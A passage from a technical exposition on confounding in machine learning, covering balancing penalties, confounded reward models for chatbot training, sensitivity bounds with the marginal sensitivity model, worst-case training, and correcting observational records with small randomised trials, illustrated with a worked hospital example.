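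The type of bird influences the photograph, so the first row applies. A good classifier's outputs differ between water and land backgrounds because the types of bird differ, and this difference in outputs disappears among photographs of the same type of bird. Makar and colleagues use weights that make bird type and background independent, so they can compare backgrounds without separating the photographs by bird type.

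The second row applies to a model that predicts whether readers will find a product review helpful, where the text influences their votes. If book reviews tend to be more positive and book buyers also vote more often, the type of product confounds sentiment and votes. Across all reviews, the part of the text unaffected by sentiment is independent of sentiment. Comparing only helpful reviews would make the two dependent, because a poorly written review that got many votes probably had something else in its favour, such as being about a book, and book reviews tend to be more positive.

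Veitch and colleagues tested both penalties by fine-tuning BERT on Amazon reviews. In one experiment they attached a meaningless suffix to the words "the" and "a" so that it was associated with the star rating, then switched the suffix in the test reviews. The switch changed as few as 1.4% of predictions with the conditional penalty and 2.8% with the other, and strong versions of the other penalty made the model much less accurate. On real reviews where the label influenced the text, the wrong penalty made predictions more sensitive to sentiment.

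The correct penalty also improved accuracy when the association changed. In the training data for the helpfulness task, sentiment matched the label in 30% of reviews. An ordinary model did worse than chance when sentiment matched the label in 80% of reviews. Models with the correct penalty were much more stable, though slightly less accurate on the original data.

Satisfying the condition doesn't prove that a model ignores the attribute, because the condition concerns averages over many texts. It can also be hard to enforce, because conditional penalties compare small groups. With batches of 16 photographs, the waterbird data would average fewer than one waterbird on land per batch. Makar and colleagues found that with such small batches, models trained with the conditional penalty were much less accurate than models trained with their own penalty.

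### Correcting the inputs in deployment

Correcting the training data may not be enough if the model's inputs still carry the confounder's influence. Chaibub Neto, Snyder and colleagues (2020), in *Stable predictions for health related anticausal prediction tasks affected by selection biases*, show this with a linear model in which the outcome Y and a confounder C both affect the input X:

X = aY + bC + noise

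The usual prediction is X times a coefficient k, with all variables centred at zero. Its mean squared error in deployment is

Var(Y) + k² Var(X) − 2k Cov(X, Y)

Correcting the training data changes k but not Var(X) or Cov(X, Y), which come from the deployment population and depend on how strongly Y and C are associated there. The proposed correction estimates b from the training data and subtracts bC from the input in both training and deployment. This leaves aY plus noise, which does not depend on the association between Y and C.

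The table shows the size of the effect when a, b and all the variances are 1 and the correlation between Y and C is 0.8 in training. It gives the mean squared error for three correlations in deployment.

| Correction | 0.8 | 0 | −0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.68 | 1.06 |
| Weights in training | 0.31 | 0.67 | 1.02 |
| Subtraction in training only | 0.35 | 0.75 | 1.15 |
| Subtraction in training and deployment | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

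Subtracting the confounder only in training is worse than doing nothing in all three columns, because the model comes to rely too heavily on an input that is cleaner in training than in deployment. Weighting gives the best possible k for an unconfounded deployment population, but its error is still 0.67, compared with 0.50 when the confounder's influence is also removed from the inputs. The full correction does worse than the others if the old association persists.

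This is consistent with the bird results, because Makar and colleagues assume that the image contains enough information for the network to learn to separate the bird from the background. A network given only a single number that mixes outcome and confounder cannot separate the two.

The full correction requires that the confounder be recorded in deployment and that its effect on the inputs stay the same. Age is often recorded. Chaibub Neto and colleagues tested their method on phone accelerometer data from people with and without Parkinson's disease, with age as the confounder. They trained on 2,933 records and reversed the association between age and disease in the test set. Over 100 random splits, correcting both training and test inputs gave a much smaller drop in AUC than matching, weighting or subtracting in the training data alone. All the corrections lowered the AUC when the association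 stayed the same.

### Preferences tied to the type of prompt

A reward model scores each answer, and developers usually fit the scores so that the further the first answer's score is above the second's, the more likely a person is to prefer the first. As in the helpfulness example, the text influences the person's judgement. If the person's aims influence both that judgement and which prompts they write, the model may attribute an effect of those aims to the prompt or the style of the answer.

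In their experiment on helpfulness and harmlessness, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar gave the models each person's aim and varied how often that aim appeared with its usual type of prompt.

They compared three models. The base model took the aim as an extra input, and the multihead model had a separate output for each aim, much like TARNet. The adversarial model added a second network trained to predict the aim from the shared representation, while the representation was trained to prevent this. This adversarial training is another form of balancing, so it can also discard information that matters for the preference.

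Kobalczyk and van der Schaar report that learning a causal representation can make a reward model more robust. But accuracy on the crossed cases, which pair one aim with the prompts that usually go with the other, fell as the association grew, and even the adversarial model could not prevent this when the training data contained no such cases. If the aims and prompt types are equally common, 1,000 judgements have the same effective sample sizes as the hospital's treated patients, about 360 at an association of 90% and 40 at 99%. At 100%, the weights for the crossed cases are undefined, and a model could predict those cases only with an assumption about how aims and prompts combine.

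The experiment's data are simpler than most preference data, because there are only two aims and the model is given the one that applies. The crossed labels are also synthetic, so the accuracies depend partly on how well those labels represent real people's judgements. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend that developers intervene in how they collect preferences instead of relying only on what users happen to provide.

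Some confounders may change while a rater is working. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers whether changes in a rater's state during a session systematically distort the labels. Such changes would mostly add noise if the prompts were in random order, but if one type of prompt usually came last, tiredness could be confounded with prompt type.

### Optimising a confounded reward

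A reward model's errors become more serious when it is used to train a chatbot, because the chatbot learns to produce whatever scores well. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) analyses a reward that combines true acceptability with an irrelevant feature. A standard form of training multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(reward/λ) and then rescales the probabilities, where a smaller λ means stronger optimisation.

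Suppose long answers were acceptable 80% of the time in the preference data and short ones 40% of the time, because expert users asked for detail. The reward model scores long answers 0.8 and short ones 0.4. In deployment, other users accept 40% of long answers and 60% of short ones. A chatbot that writes equal numbers of each has 50% of its answers accepted. After training with λ = 0.1, 98% of its answers are long and the acceptance rate falls to 40%. The paper proves that the same reversal can occur with a reward that looked predictive in training.

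Several methods try to make the reward independent of length. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) sorts answers into bins by length and penalises the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the bins. This penalty matches the condition Veitch and colleagues derived for confounded data where the text influences the label. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) separates the representation into causal and non-causal parts. On mathematical problems, its average reward for preferred answers hardly changed with length (the standard deviation across bins was 0.03).

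A reward that does not vary with length can still be wrong, since some questions need long answers. The invariance that Veitch and colleagues define excludes every effect of the attribute, even one that helps prediction in all populations. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that balancing the lengths in the data, or using a separate output for length, made rewards less dependent on length but lowered overall accuracy, and that failures more than doubled on prompts where people preferred the longer answer. The paper also argues that removing one irrelevant feature redirects the chatbot's training towards others, such as agreement with the user's opinions.

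Another approach is to create the missing comparisons. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) generates pairs of answers that differ mainly in one relevant quality and labels the better one. Because rewriting an answer can also change its style, the paper adds pairs of answers to an unrelated question and labels them as ties. These ties train a model that had learned to reward bullet points not to favour an irrelevant answer for having them. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, 2026) uses people's stated reasons for their choices and reports up to 1.5 times the reward accuracy of other methods under distribution shift. This method depends on people giving their real reasons.

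### Weights and doubly robust estimates for preferences

Clicks and upvotes are cheaper than paid comparisons, but users tend to react to answers they feel strongly about. *CausalRM* weights each reaction by the inverse of the probability that the user would give one, and adjusts the loss for mistaken clicks. The weights correct the selection bias only if recorded variables explain who reacts. If the strength of a user's opinion affects whether they react in ways that the text and the user's history do not predict, the opinion is a hidden confounder.

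Inverse-propensity weighting had mixed results in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026). The table shows the root mean squared error of the predicted rewards on three preference datasets.

| Dataset | Without weights | With weights |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.437 | 0.452 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.423 | 0.410 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.333 | 0.272 |

The paper attributes part of the difficulty to treating no reaction as a negative judgement. Its own method, which does not do this, performed best.

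*Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) adapts doubly robust estimation to chatbot training. Here the propensity is the probability that the reference policy, the model that wrote the answers in the dataset, would produce a given answer. A preference model replaces the loss model. The method is consistent if either the propensity or the preference model is correct.

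For example, suppose people prefer a long answer to some fixed alternative 70% of the time and a short one 40% of the time. The reference policy writes 20% long answers and the new chatbot writes 80%, so people would prefer the new chatbot's answers 64% of the time. A preference model that predicts 50% for every answer would miss this. The doubly robust estimate adds the model's errors on the recorded answers, with weights of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 for long answers and 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25 for short ones:

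50% + 0.2 × 4 × 20% − 0.8 × 0.25 × 10% = 64%

If the developer also wrongly believed that the reference policy wrote 40% long answers, the estimate would be only 55%.

*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning* (2025) combines a simple reward model with a more flexible preference model that does not require every answer to have a single score. The preference model reduces the harm when the reward model has the wrong form.

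Developers can often calculate the reference policy's probabilities exactly from the model that wrote the answers. This makes the propensities more reliable than a hospital's, but they describe only the choice of answer, not why certain people wrote certain prompts. If medical experts supplied most of the technical questions but other users will ask them in deployment, the 70% and 40% in the example are the experts' preferences, and the estimate of 64% is correct only for experts.

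## Bounding the error when the confounder was not recorded

Importance weights, richer models and balanced representations all need records that include the confounder. Without the severity column, every importance weight is 1, so the weighted error of the crude rule, which predicts that no treated patient will recover, stays at 14% however many records there are. No method can calculate the true deployment error of 30% from these records, because a hospital with a different deployment error could have produced the same records.

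### Two hospitals with the same records

In a hypothetical hospital where severity makes no difference, every patient has a 14% chance of recovery with the treatment and a 41% chance without it, and the doctors toss a coin to decide who gets it. The table compares this hospital with the original one.

| | Original hospital | Coin-toss hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered, of 1,000 treated | 140 | 140 |
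| Recovered, of 1,000 untreated | 410 | 410 |
| Untreated who would have recovered with treatment | 460 | 140 |
| Error of the crude rule if everyone receives treatment | 30% | 14% |

The records contain only the first two rows, which are identical. The treatment raises the recovery rate by five points at the original hospital and lowers it by 27 points at the other, so the records do not even determine whether it helps.

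*What Makes Treatment Effects Identifiable?* (Cai, Kalavasis and colleagues, 2025) gives an exact condition for when unlimited records determine the average effect of a treatment. Any two worlds that the analyst's assumptions allow must either have the same average outcome or differ in something the records would show, such as the distribution of the recorded variables or the share of patients who received the treatment and had a particular outcome. The two hospitals fail this test. At the original one, 30% of patients would recover with treatment and 23% of those received it, while at the other the figures are 14% and 50%. The records at both hospitals therefore show the same share of patients as treated and recovered, 7%.

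Cai and colleagues also prove that the effect is identifiable despite hidden confounding under some assumptions about the outcome distributions. That doesn't help here because the outcome is yes-or-no, so its average determines its whole distribution and no other feature of the distribution can distinguish the hospitals.

### Limiting the hidden confounder's influence

The hospital can still bound its error if it assumes a limit on how strongly the hidden confounder affected treatment. The usual form of this assumption is the marginal sensitivity model, which Zhiqiang Tan introduced in 2006. Let e(x) be the propensity given the recorded variables, and e(x, u) the propensity given the hidden confounder as well. The model assumes that

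1/Λ ≤ [ e(x, u) / (1 − e(x, u)) ] / [ e(x) / (1 − e(x)) ] ≤ Λ

The bound assumes that knowing the hidden confounder would change the odds of treatment by at most a factor of Λ. If Λ is 1, there is no hidden confounding. If Λ is 2 and the recorded propensity is 50%, the true propensity is between 33% and 67%.

A limit on the propensity also limits the importance weight. Among patients with the same records, the missing part of the weight is e(x) / e(x, u), which must lie between

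e(x) + (1 − e(x)) / Λ and e(x) + (1 − e(x)) × Λ

When the hospital data omit severity, e(x) is 0.5, so Λ = 2 gives weights between 0.75 and 1.5. The weights must also average 1. Dorn and Guo (2021), in *Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Inverse Propensity Weighting via Quantile Balancing*, derive the weights that maximize the weighted average loss. For an error rate, these weights are largest for the share 1/(1 + Λ) of treated patients with the highest losses and smallest for the others.

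With Λ = 2, a third of the treated patients can have a weight of 1.5. The crude rule is wrong about only 140 of the 1,000, so all of its mistakes get this weight:

error ≤ 140 × 1.5 / 1,000 = 21%

With Λ = 9, the bound is 52%, the upper limit found earlier for the network that dropped severity.

| Λ | True propensity | Weights | Range of possible errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 | 14% |
| 2 | 33% to 67% | 0.75 to 1.5 | 10.5% to 21% |
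| 3.3 | 23% to 77% | 0.65 to 2.1 | 9% to 30% |
| 9 | 10% to 90% | 0.56 to 5 | 8% to 52% |
| No limit | 0% to 100% | 0.5 and above | 7% to 57% |

The last row is the assumption-free bound.

Severity changes the odds of treatment by a factor of nine, so 9 is the smallest value of Λ for which the assumption is true. With Λ = 9, the bound is 52%, well above the true error of 30%, because the model limits only how the confounder affects treatment. It allows a confounder that predicts recovery perfectly, whereas only half of the mild patients recover with treatment. For the same reason, a hospital that assumed Λ = 3.3 would still get a valid bound, even though the assumption would be false. With Λ = 2, the bound would be below the true error.

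Dorn and Guo prove that the range cannot be narrowed without further assumptions. For any weights that stay within the limits and average 1 among patients with the same records, they construct a hypothetical world that produces the recorded data, is consistent with Λ, and has a deployment average equal to the one the weights give.

The requirement about patients with the same records matters when the hospital has recorded some confounders but not others. In the earlier frailty example, the hospital records severity but not frailty, and doctors treat 95% of robust severe patients, compared with 90% of severe patients overall. The odds of treatment are therefore 19 instead of 9, so Λ is at least 2.1, and the figure is the same for mild patients. The worst-case error is then 11% among severe patients and 74% among mild ones, for an average of 42%. The chi-squared bound for this example was 48%.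 An earlier method by Zhao, Small and Bhattacharya, which doesn't require the weights to average 1 within each level of severity, gives 50%.

The model also works for outcomes with no maximum. Suppose half the patients received the treatment, and the treated patients' lengths of stay follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of five days. With Λ = 2, the average stay if everyone received the treatment would be within 1.4 days of the average among the treated. Recording variables that predict the outcome well would narrow this range, because the hidden confounder could then affect only the variation that those variables don't explain.

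In practice, the analyst has to estimate the propensities and, for a continuous outcome, the point that separates high from low outcomes among similar patients. Dorn and Guo prove that if the outcome is continuous and the propensities are accurate, a bad estimate of this point makes the range too wide in large samples, never too narrow. Sampling error adds more uncertainty. With 1,000 treated patients, the 95% interval around the hospital's 21% runs from about 18% to 24%.

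### Choosing Λ

The coin-toss hospital satisfies the model with Λ = 1 and the original hospital needs Λ = 9, but their records are the same, so the choice of Λ has to come from outside the records. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026) say in *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* that policymakers choose Λ based on how strong they believe the hidden confounding is.

Analysts can inform those beliefs by comparing the hidden confounder with recorded variables, a method statisticians call benchmarking or calibration. The analyst leaves out one recorded variable at a time and sees how much the estimated odds of treatment change. Suppose the hospital's records omit severity but show which patients came by ambulance. Half of them did, and 62.5% of those were severe cases, compared with 37.5% of the others. Doctors looked only at severity, so they treated 60% of the ambulance patients and 40% of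 the others. Leaving out the ambulance variable changes the estimated odds of treatment by a factor of 1.5.

If the hospital assumed that the hidden confounder was no stronger than ambulance arrival, it would set Λ to 1.5 and get a bound of 18%. But among patients who arrived in the same way, severity changes the odds by a factor of up to 13.5, which the hospital could not have learned from data on ambulance arrival.

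*Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data* (2025) says that benchmarks imply no bound on the real confounder unless the analyst assumes that it resembles the recorded variables. For the marginal sensitivity model, *Sensitivity Analysis for Clustered Observational Studies* (2025) states the assumption that omitting the hidden confounder causes the same worst-case error in an individual's weight as omitting the recorded one. *Relative Bias Under Imperfect Identification in Observational Causal Inference* (2025) warns that benchmarking cannot rule out confounding. All three papers still recommend benchmarking to researchers who know a lot about what drives treatment or outcomes in their field.

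The choice of benchmark matters too. If the records contained two nearly identical severity scores, leaving out either one would change almost nothing, and severity would look unimportant. McClean, Branson and Kennedy (2024), in *Calibrated sensitivity models*, suggest leaving out groups of related variables to avoid this. They also build the comparison into the model by assuming that

hidden confounding ≤ Γ × measured confounding

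where Γ is a ratio that the analyst chooses. If we measure confounding by the change in the error estimate, adjusting for ambulance arrival raises the hospital's figure from 14.0% to 14.4%, while adjusting for severity as well would raise it to 30%. Γ would have to be about 42. McClean and colleagues acknowledge that analysts could abuse the method by picking weak benchmarks, which make the Γ needed to overturn a result look impressively large. They also show that measured confounding is itself uncertain, and that accounting for this can make a conclusion look either more or less robust.

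The hospital can report the Λ at which its conclusion would change, instead of choosing one value. If it can tolerate an error of 25%, that Λ is 2.6. The hospital can then ask its doctors whether any factor missing from the records could have moved a patient's chance of treatment from 50% to above 72% or below 28%. This question is easier for doctors to discuss than Λ itself, though their answer is still a judgement. Evidence from outside the records is better where it exists. For example, in a study of job training, Jin and colleagues chose Λ by comparing their bounds with bounds based on randomised eligibility.

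### A limit that needs no Λ

Jung and Kang use the propensity alone to bound how far the outcomes of the treated can differ from the outcomes if everyone were treated, so they don't have to choose a sensitivity parameter.

1. Compare the treated patients with all patients, including their hidden characteristics and the treatment they received. Restricting a population to the treated multiplies the probability of each treated case by 1/e and sets the probability of every untreated case to zero, where e is the propensity. An f-divergence averages a convex function f of this ratio over the whole population, so it equals e × f(1/e) + (1 − e) × f(0).
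2. Now give both groups the treatment. The same mechanism turns each patient's characteristics into an outcome, and applying the same mechanism to two populations can never increase an f-divergence between them. The divergence between the outcomes is therefore no larger than the figure from step 1.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is at most −ln e, and total variation, the largest difference in the probability of any event, is at most 1 − e. At the hospital, where e = 0.5, these bounds are 0.69 and 0.50, while the true values are 0.07 and 0.16.

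These limits gave the crude rule maximum errors of 70% and 64%, both looser than the assumption-free bound of 57%. They are looser because a divergence measures only how much the two populations differ, while the assumption-free bound uses the fact that treated patients make up half of the deployment population. If doctors had treated nine in ten patients, the total variation bound would be 24%, close to the assumption-free 23%.

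Jung and Kang also tested their method on the IHDP infant data after hiding 20 of the 25 variables. Their bounds contained the true average outcome across the whole range of estimated propensities. For a yes-or-no outcome, however, the simpler calculation gives a better guarantee.

### Training for the worst case

A developer can also use the worst-case weights during training, to find the model whose highest possible error is lowest. This looks difficult, because the worst weights depend on the model and change as it learns. Sahoo, Lei and Wager (2022), in *Learning from a Biased Sample*, reduce it to minimising a single average over the training records. If the weights lie between a and b, each record contributes

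a × L + (1 − a) × α(x) + (b − a) × max(L − α(x), 0)

The developer fits the function α together with the model. Among people with the same records, α is the threshold between high and low losses. For the crude rule with Λ = 2, the best threshold is 0, and the average is 0.75 × 14% + 0 + 0.75 × 14% = 21%, as before.

Suppose the hospital uses this method to predict a single probability of recovery under treatment, with squared-error loss. The table shows the result for different values of Λ.

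| Λ | Predicted recovery rate | Highest error that Λ allows | Actual error if everyone receives treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 0.120 | 0.236 |
| 2 | 21% | 0.166 | 0.218 |
| 3.3 | 30% | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| 9 | 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 |

With Λ = 9, the robust model predicts 50% for everyone. Its error is 0.25 whatever the true recovery rate is, while the ordinary prediction of 14% could have an error as high as 0.40. But the robust model's actual error is higher than the ordinary model's, because the guarantee covers only the worst case and the original hospital is not the worst case.

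Sahoo and colleagues instead assume that people's outcomes change their probability of entering the sample by at most a factor of Γ, compared with others who have the same recorded variables. This sets a to 1/Γ and b to Γ. At the hospital, doctors treat mild patients at a fifth of the average rate, so Γ would be 5 and the crude rule's bound would be 70%. This exceeds the assumption-free bound of 57% because the method does not use the number of untreated patients. The method is better suited to surveys, where analysts may know little about the people who did not respond.

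The paper also explains why the limit should apply among people with the same recorded variables rather than to the whole sample. Suppose outcomes in one group are 4 with probability two thirds and −4 otherwise, while another group, three times as common, has outcomes of 10 and −10 with the same probabilities. Ordinary predictions are 1.3 for the first group and 3.3 for the second. With Γ = 1.5, the conditional method predicts 0 for both, since a biased sample could explain the excess of positive outcomes. A method that limits bias only in the whole sample leaves the first prediction at 1.3 but lowers the second to 1.0, because the largest losses occur in the second group. This reverses the order of the two predictions.

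Sahoo and colleagues tested both versions on intensive-care stays, with artificial shifts, and on mental health surveys. In the survey study, they trained models on an online survey with a low response rate and tested them on a telephone survey with a higher one. In both studies, the conditional version gave a better trade-off between accuracy in the training population and in the target population.

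### Deciding whom to treat

Jin and colleagues apply the same idea to treatment decisions. They estimate the lowest and highest average outcomes that Λ allows with and without treatment, then choose a policy by one of two criteria. Under max-min welfare, the policy treats a patient if the lowest possible outcome with treatment is better than the lowest without it. Max-min improvement is more cautious and requires the lowest possible outcome with treatment to be better than the highest without it. If Λ is large enough, a policy based on max-min improvement is, apart from estimation error, at least as good on average as treating nobody.

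At the hospital with no record of severity, Λ = 2 implies a recovery rate of 10.5% to 21% with treatment and 31% to 56% without it. The treatment appears harmful throughout these ranges, although treating everyone would actually raise the recovery rate from 25% to 30%. The range of possible effects first includes zero at Λ = 2.9 and the true effect at Λ = 3.5. Under both criteria, the best choice is still to treat no one at Λ = 3.5 and at every larger Λ. The hospital then avoids the risk of harming patients but gives up the five-point gain in recovery.

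Both criteria can be combined with restrictions on the policy, such as a budget or a requirement that it be a simple decision tree. Jin and colleagues prove that the gap between the learned policy's worst-case result and the best achievable worst-case result shrinks as the sample grows, even if flexible machine-learning estimates of the propensities and outcomes converge fairly slowly. The proof assumes continuous outcomes.

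In a reanalysis of a US job training programme, the standard method recommended treating almost everyone, while the robust method increasingly selected people with more education and lower previous earnings as Λ rose. For the US preschool programme Head Start, the standard method recommended enrolling no children, while the robust method favoured those from poorer families with less educated mothers. The reanalysis shows that the recommendations change, but not that the new policies would produce better outcomes.

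### Prediction intervals that allow for a hidden confounder

Bounds on average error give little information about how wrong a single prediction might be. Conformal prediction puts an interval around each prediction. The developer sets aside some records, measures how far the model's predictions were from the outcomes, and finds the distance within which, say, 90% of the predictions fell. The interval extends that distance, adjusted slightly for sample size, on either side of a new prediction. If new patients come from the same population, the intervals contain at least 90% of their outcomes on average. This holds however poor the model is, though a poor model will have wide intervals.

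If the developer has records only of treated patients and everyone will receive the treatment, patients whose outcomes fall outside the prediction intervals may make up a larger share of the deployment population than of the records. Importance weights correct for this when the confounder is recorded. When it is hidden, the developer can widen the intervals until they reach the required coverage under the worst-case weights that Λ allows.

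Suppose half of the patients received the treatment, and the model's errors in predicting their length of stay are normal with a standard deviation of five days. Ordinary 90% intervals would extend 8.2 days either side of the prediction. With Λ = 2, each missed patient could count 1.5 times, so the intervals can miss at most 6.7% of the treated patients and must extend 9.2 days. With Λ = 9, a miss could count five times, so the intervals can miss at most 2% and must extend 11.6 days. With no limit on Λ, no finite width would guarantee 90% coverage.

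This gives a guarantee about individual outcomes without assuming anything about the shape of their distribution. However, the guarantee holds only on average over patients, so the intervals could cover 95% of mild cases and 85% of severe ones. It also depends on accurate propensities given the recorded variables, and it can fail if Λ is too small.

### Regularisation as a correction for confounding

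The methods that use Λ all limit the strength of the confounder. *Causal Regularization* (Janzing, 2019) instead makes an assumption about how the confounding arose. In the basic version, the outcome is Y = Xa + E, where a holds the causal coefficients, and both the inputs X and the term E depend on many hidden sources. The sources' influences on the outcome form a random vector that is equally likely to point in any direction.

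Under this assumption, confounding resembles overfitting. In a small sample, noise correlates with the inputs by chance and distorts the fitted coefficients. The random influences of the hidden sources distort them in the same way, even with unlimited data. Janzing proves that the relevant covariances follow the same distribution in the two cases, with the number of hidden sources in place of the number of records. Ridge and lasso regression, which penalise large coefficients to prevent overfitting, can therefore also reduce the effect of confounding.

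Cross-validation is unsuitable for choosing the strength of the penalty because the held-out records are confounded too. Janzing's ConCorr algorithm estimates the amount of confounding from the direction of the fitted coefficient vector, because this kind of confounding tends to produce large coefficients along directions in which the inputs vary little. It then strengthens the penalty until the vector has the length that this estimate implies.

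In simulations with 30 inputs, 1,000 records and confounding of the assumed kind, ConCorr with ridge regression clearly improved on both the unpenalised coefficients and coefficients of zero in 69% of runs. It was clearly worse than at least one of them in 8%. Ridge regression with cross-validation clearly improved on both in 8% of runs and was clearly worse than at least one in 56%. Janzing also tested ConCorr on data from an optical device with a known confounder. It made a significant difference in three of the nine cases with room for improvement and did no harm in the other six.

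A second theorem covers nonlinear models. The hidden sources may affect the inputs in any way, but their effect on the outcome must be additive and again random in direction. Then, with high probability, every model f in a class satisfies

deployment risk ≤ training risk + 2b × √( V × β × (d + 1) / ℓ )

Here V is the variance that the hidden sources add to the outcome, ℓ is the number of sources, and b limits the typical distance between f and the causal function. d is the number of independent ways the class can correlate with the sources, and a larger β makes the bound more likely to hold. The paper omits the factor of 2, but a simple case shows it is necessary. If X and the source are the same standard normal variable, Y = cX purely through confounding, and f(X) = kX, then the training risk is (c − k)² and the deployment risk is c² + k², a difference of 2ck.

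With V and b equal to 1, d = 9 and β = 3, the bound fails about 1% of the time. The margin is 0.35 with 1,000 hidden sources and 3.5 with ten. A margin of 3.5 is useless because the gap can never exceed 2 in this case. Janzing says the theorem offers qualitative insight more than practical bounds, since nobody observes ℓ, d or b, and asks readers not to quote the results without stating their strong assumptions.

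The original hospital does not fit those assumptions, because severity is a single confounder that systematically affects both treatment and recovery. Penalising the treatment effect would shrink the estimate from −27 points towards zero but could never make it positive. With the strongest penalty, the model would predict the overall recovery rate, 27.5%, for everyone. If everyone then received the treatment, its squared error would be 0.211, compared with 0.236 for the unpenalised prediction of 14%. At the coin-toss hospital, the same penalty would raise the error from 0.120 to 0.139.

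## Using a small randomised sample or stand-ins for the confounder

The crude rule predicts that no treated patient will recover. Its error in deployment would be 30% instead of 14%, but the hospital can't learn this from its records if they omit severity. It can estimate the error from a small group of patients treated at random or, under stronger assumptions, from recorded variables that depend on severity.

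### How many randomised patients the hospital needs

Suppose the hospital draws patients at random from everyone it plans to treat, gives them the treatment and counts the recoveries. To have an 80% chance of rejecting an error of 14% at the usual 5% significance level, when the true error is 30%, it needs about

[ (1.96 × √(0.14 × 0.86) + 0.84 × √(0.30 × 0.70)) / 0.16 ]² ≈ 45 patients

A 90% chance of detecting the gap requires about 63 patients. Measuring the error precisely takes more. With 45 patients, the 95% confidence interval for the error would run from about 17% to 43%, and narrowing it to five percentage points either way would take about 320 patients.

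If the hospital also wants to know the effect of the treatment, it has to leave some patients untreated. The effect estimated from the records is −27 points, while the true effect is +5. A trial with about 32 patients in each arm would have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, though showing that the treatment helps at all would take about 1,250 in each arm.

### Correcting the records with a trial

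Kallus, Puli and Shalit (2018), in *Removing Hidden Confounding by Experimental Grounding*, combine a large set of confounded records with a small trial, which may cover a different population. Let ω(x) be the difference in average outcome between treated and untreated people with recorded variables x, and let τ(x) be the true average effect for such people. The correction is η(x) = τ(x) − ω(x). The method has four steps:

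1. Estimate ω from the confounded records, using any method for treatment effects.
2. Give each trial participant a score, which is Y/e for treated people and −Y/(1 − e) for untreated people, where e is the trial's known probability of treatment. Among people with the same x, these scores average τ(x).
3. Subtract the estimate of ω(x) from each score and fit a linear regression of the remainder on x. The fitted line is the estimated correction.
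4. Add the correction to the estimate of ω for everyone in the records, including kinds of people the trial did not enrol.

If the hospital's records contain only treatment and recovery, the correction is a single number, 32 points, and the corrected effect is −27 + 32 = 5. The records then contribute nothing, because the estimate they give in step 1 cancels out in step 4. They become useful when they contain other variables, especially if the trial enrolled only some kinds of patients.

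The same steps work for predicting recovery under treatment, using the model's average error among randomly treated patients as the correction. In the earlier example, where patients who came by ambulance were more often severe cases, they need a different correction from the other patients.

| | By ambulance | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery rate among the treated in the records | 12.5% | 16.25% |
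| Recovery rate if everyone received treatment | 25% | 35% |
| Correction needed | 12.5 points | 18.75 points |

Suppose the trial excluded ambulance patients. The hospital could then estimate only the correction of 18.75 points. If it applied this correction to ambulance patients as well, it would predict a recovery rate of 31.25%, about six points too high. Without a correction, the prediction would be 12.5 points too low, and with the trial's own rate of 35%, it would be ten points too high. Extrapolating the correction gives the smallest error of the three here.

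Kallus and colleagues prove that the error of their estimate goes to zero in large samples if the correction is linear in the recorded variables, or has some other known form with a fixed number of parameters. The recorded variables must also vary enough in the trial to determine the correction, and in the ambulance example they do not. The records must cover the kinds of people in the trial, and taking part must be unrelated to people's potential outcomes once x is known. Assuming a linear correction is weaker than assuming ignorability, which would make the correction zero everywhere.

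The trial data can support a linear correction only within the range of x that the trial covers. If x runs from −1 to 1 in the trial and the true correction is x², the best straight line is flat at 1/3. Its error is at most 2/3 within that range, but about 8.7 at x = 3.

#### The classroom-size experiment

Kallus and colleagues tested the method on Tennessee's STAR experiment, which began in 1985 and randomly assigned pupils to small classes of 13 to 17 or regular classes of 22 to 25. They used 4,218 first-grade pupils, 1,805 of them in small classes, and took the sum of three test scores as the outcome.

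The trial was a sample of between 10% and 50% of the 2,811 pupils at rural or inner-city schools, or roughly 280 to 1,400 pupils. The confounded records came from the remaining pupils and the 1,407 at urban or suburban schools. The better-scoring half of the pupils in small classes was removed from these records, which made small classes look worse than they were. The variable for the type of area was also deleted.

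The two-step method consistently predicted effects more accurately than models trained on the trial alone or the confounded records alone, whether it used random forests or ridge regression, and its accuracy improved as the trial grew. However, removing the top half of scores in both types of area probably biased the effect by a similar amount for most pupils, which a linear correction handles well. The errors also include a lot of noise that no method could remove, because each pupil has only one observed outcome.

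### Using a trial to measure the strength of confounding

In *Hidden yet quantifiable*, De Bartolomeis, Abad and colleagues (2023) use a trial to find a lower bound on the strength of hidden confounding in the records, rather than to correct them. They measure this strength by Λ, the limit on how much a hidden confounder can multiply the odds of treatment. Starting at Λ = 1 and working upwards, they calculate the lowest and highest average effects that the records allow for each value. They reject a value if the trial's estimate falls outside this range by more than sampling error can explain. The first value they cannot reject is the lower bound. In large samples, it exceeds the true strength at most 5% of the time.

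At the hospital, Λ = 2 allows effects from −45 to −10 points, so a large trial that found an effect of +5 would rule out Λ = 2. With unlimited data, the lower bound on Λ would be 3.5. If a trial of 100 patients happened to find exactly +5, the bound would be about 1.8, and with 1,000 patients it would be about 2.7. All three bounds are well below the true value of 9. De Bartolomeis and colleagues show that the bound approaches the true strength if the confounder determines the outcomes, and approaches 1 if the confounder is unrelated to them.

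The hospital therefore can't use the lower bound as its assumed Λ. A value of 1.8 would put the crude rule's error at no more than 20%.

Rejecting Λ means that confounding is stronger than Λ, provided people with the same recorded variables have the same average effect in both studies. If they don't, this difference can lead to a rejection even when confounding is no stronger than Λ. Failing to reject Λ does not show that confounding is weak, because the trial may be too small, biases may cancel out on average, or confounding may be strong among people the trial excluded.

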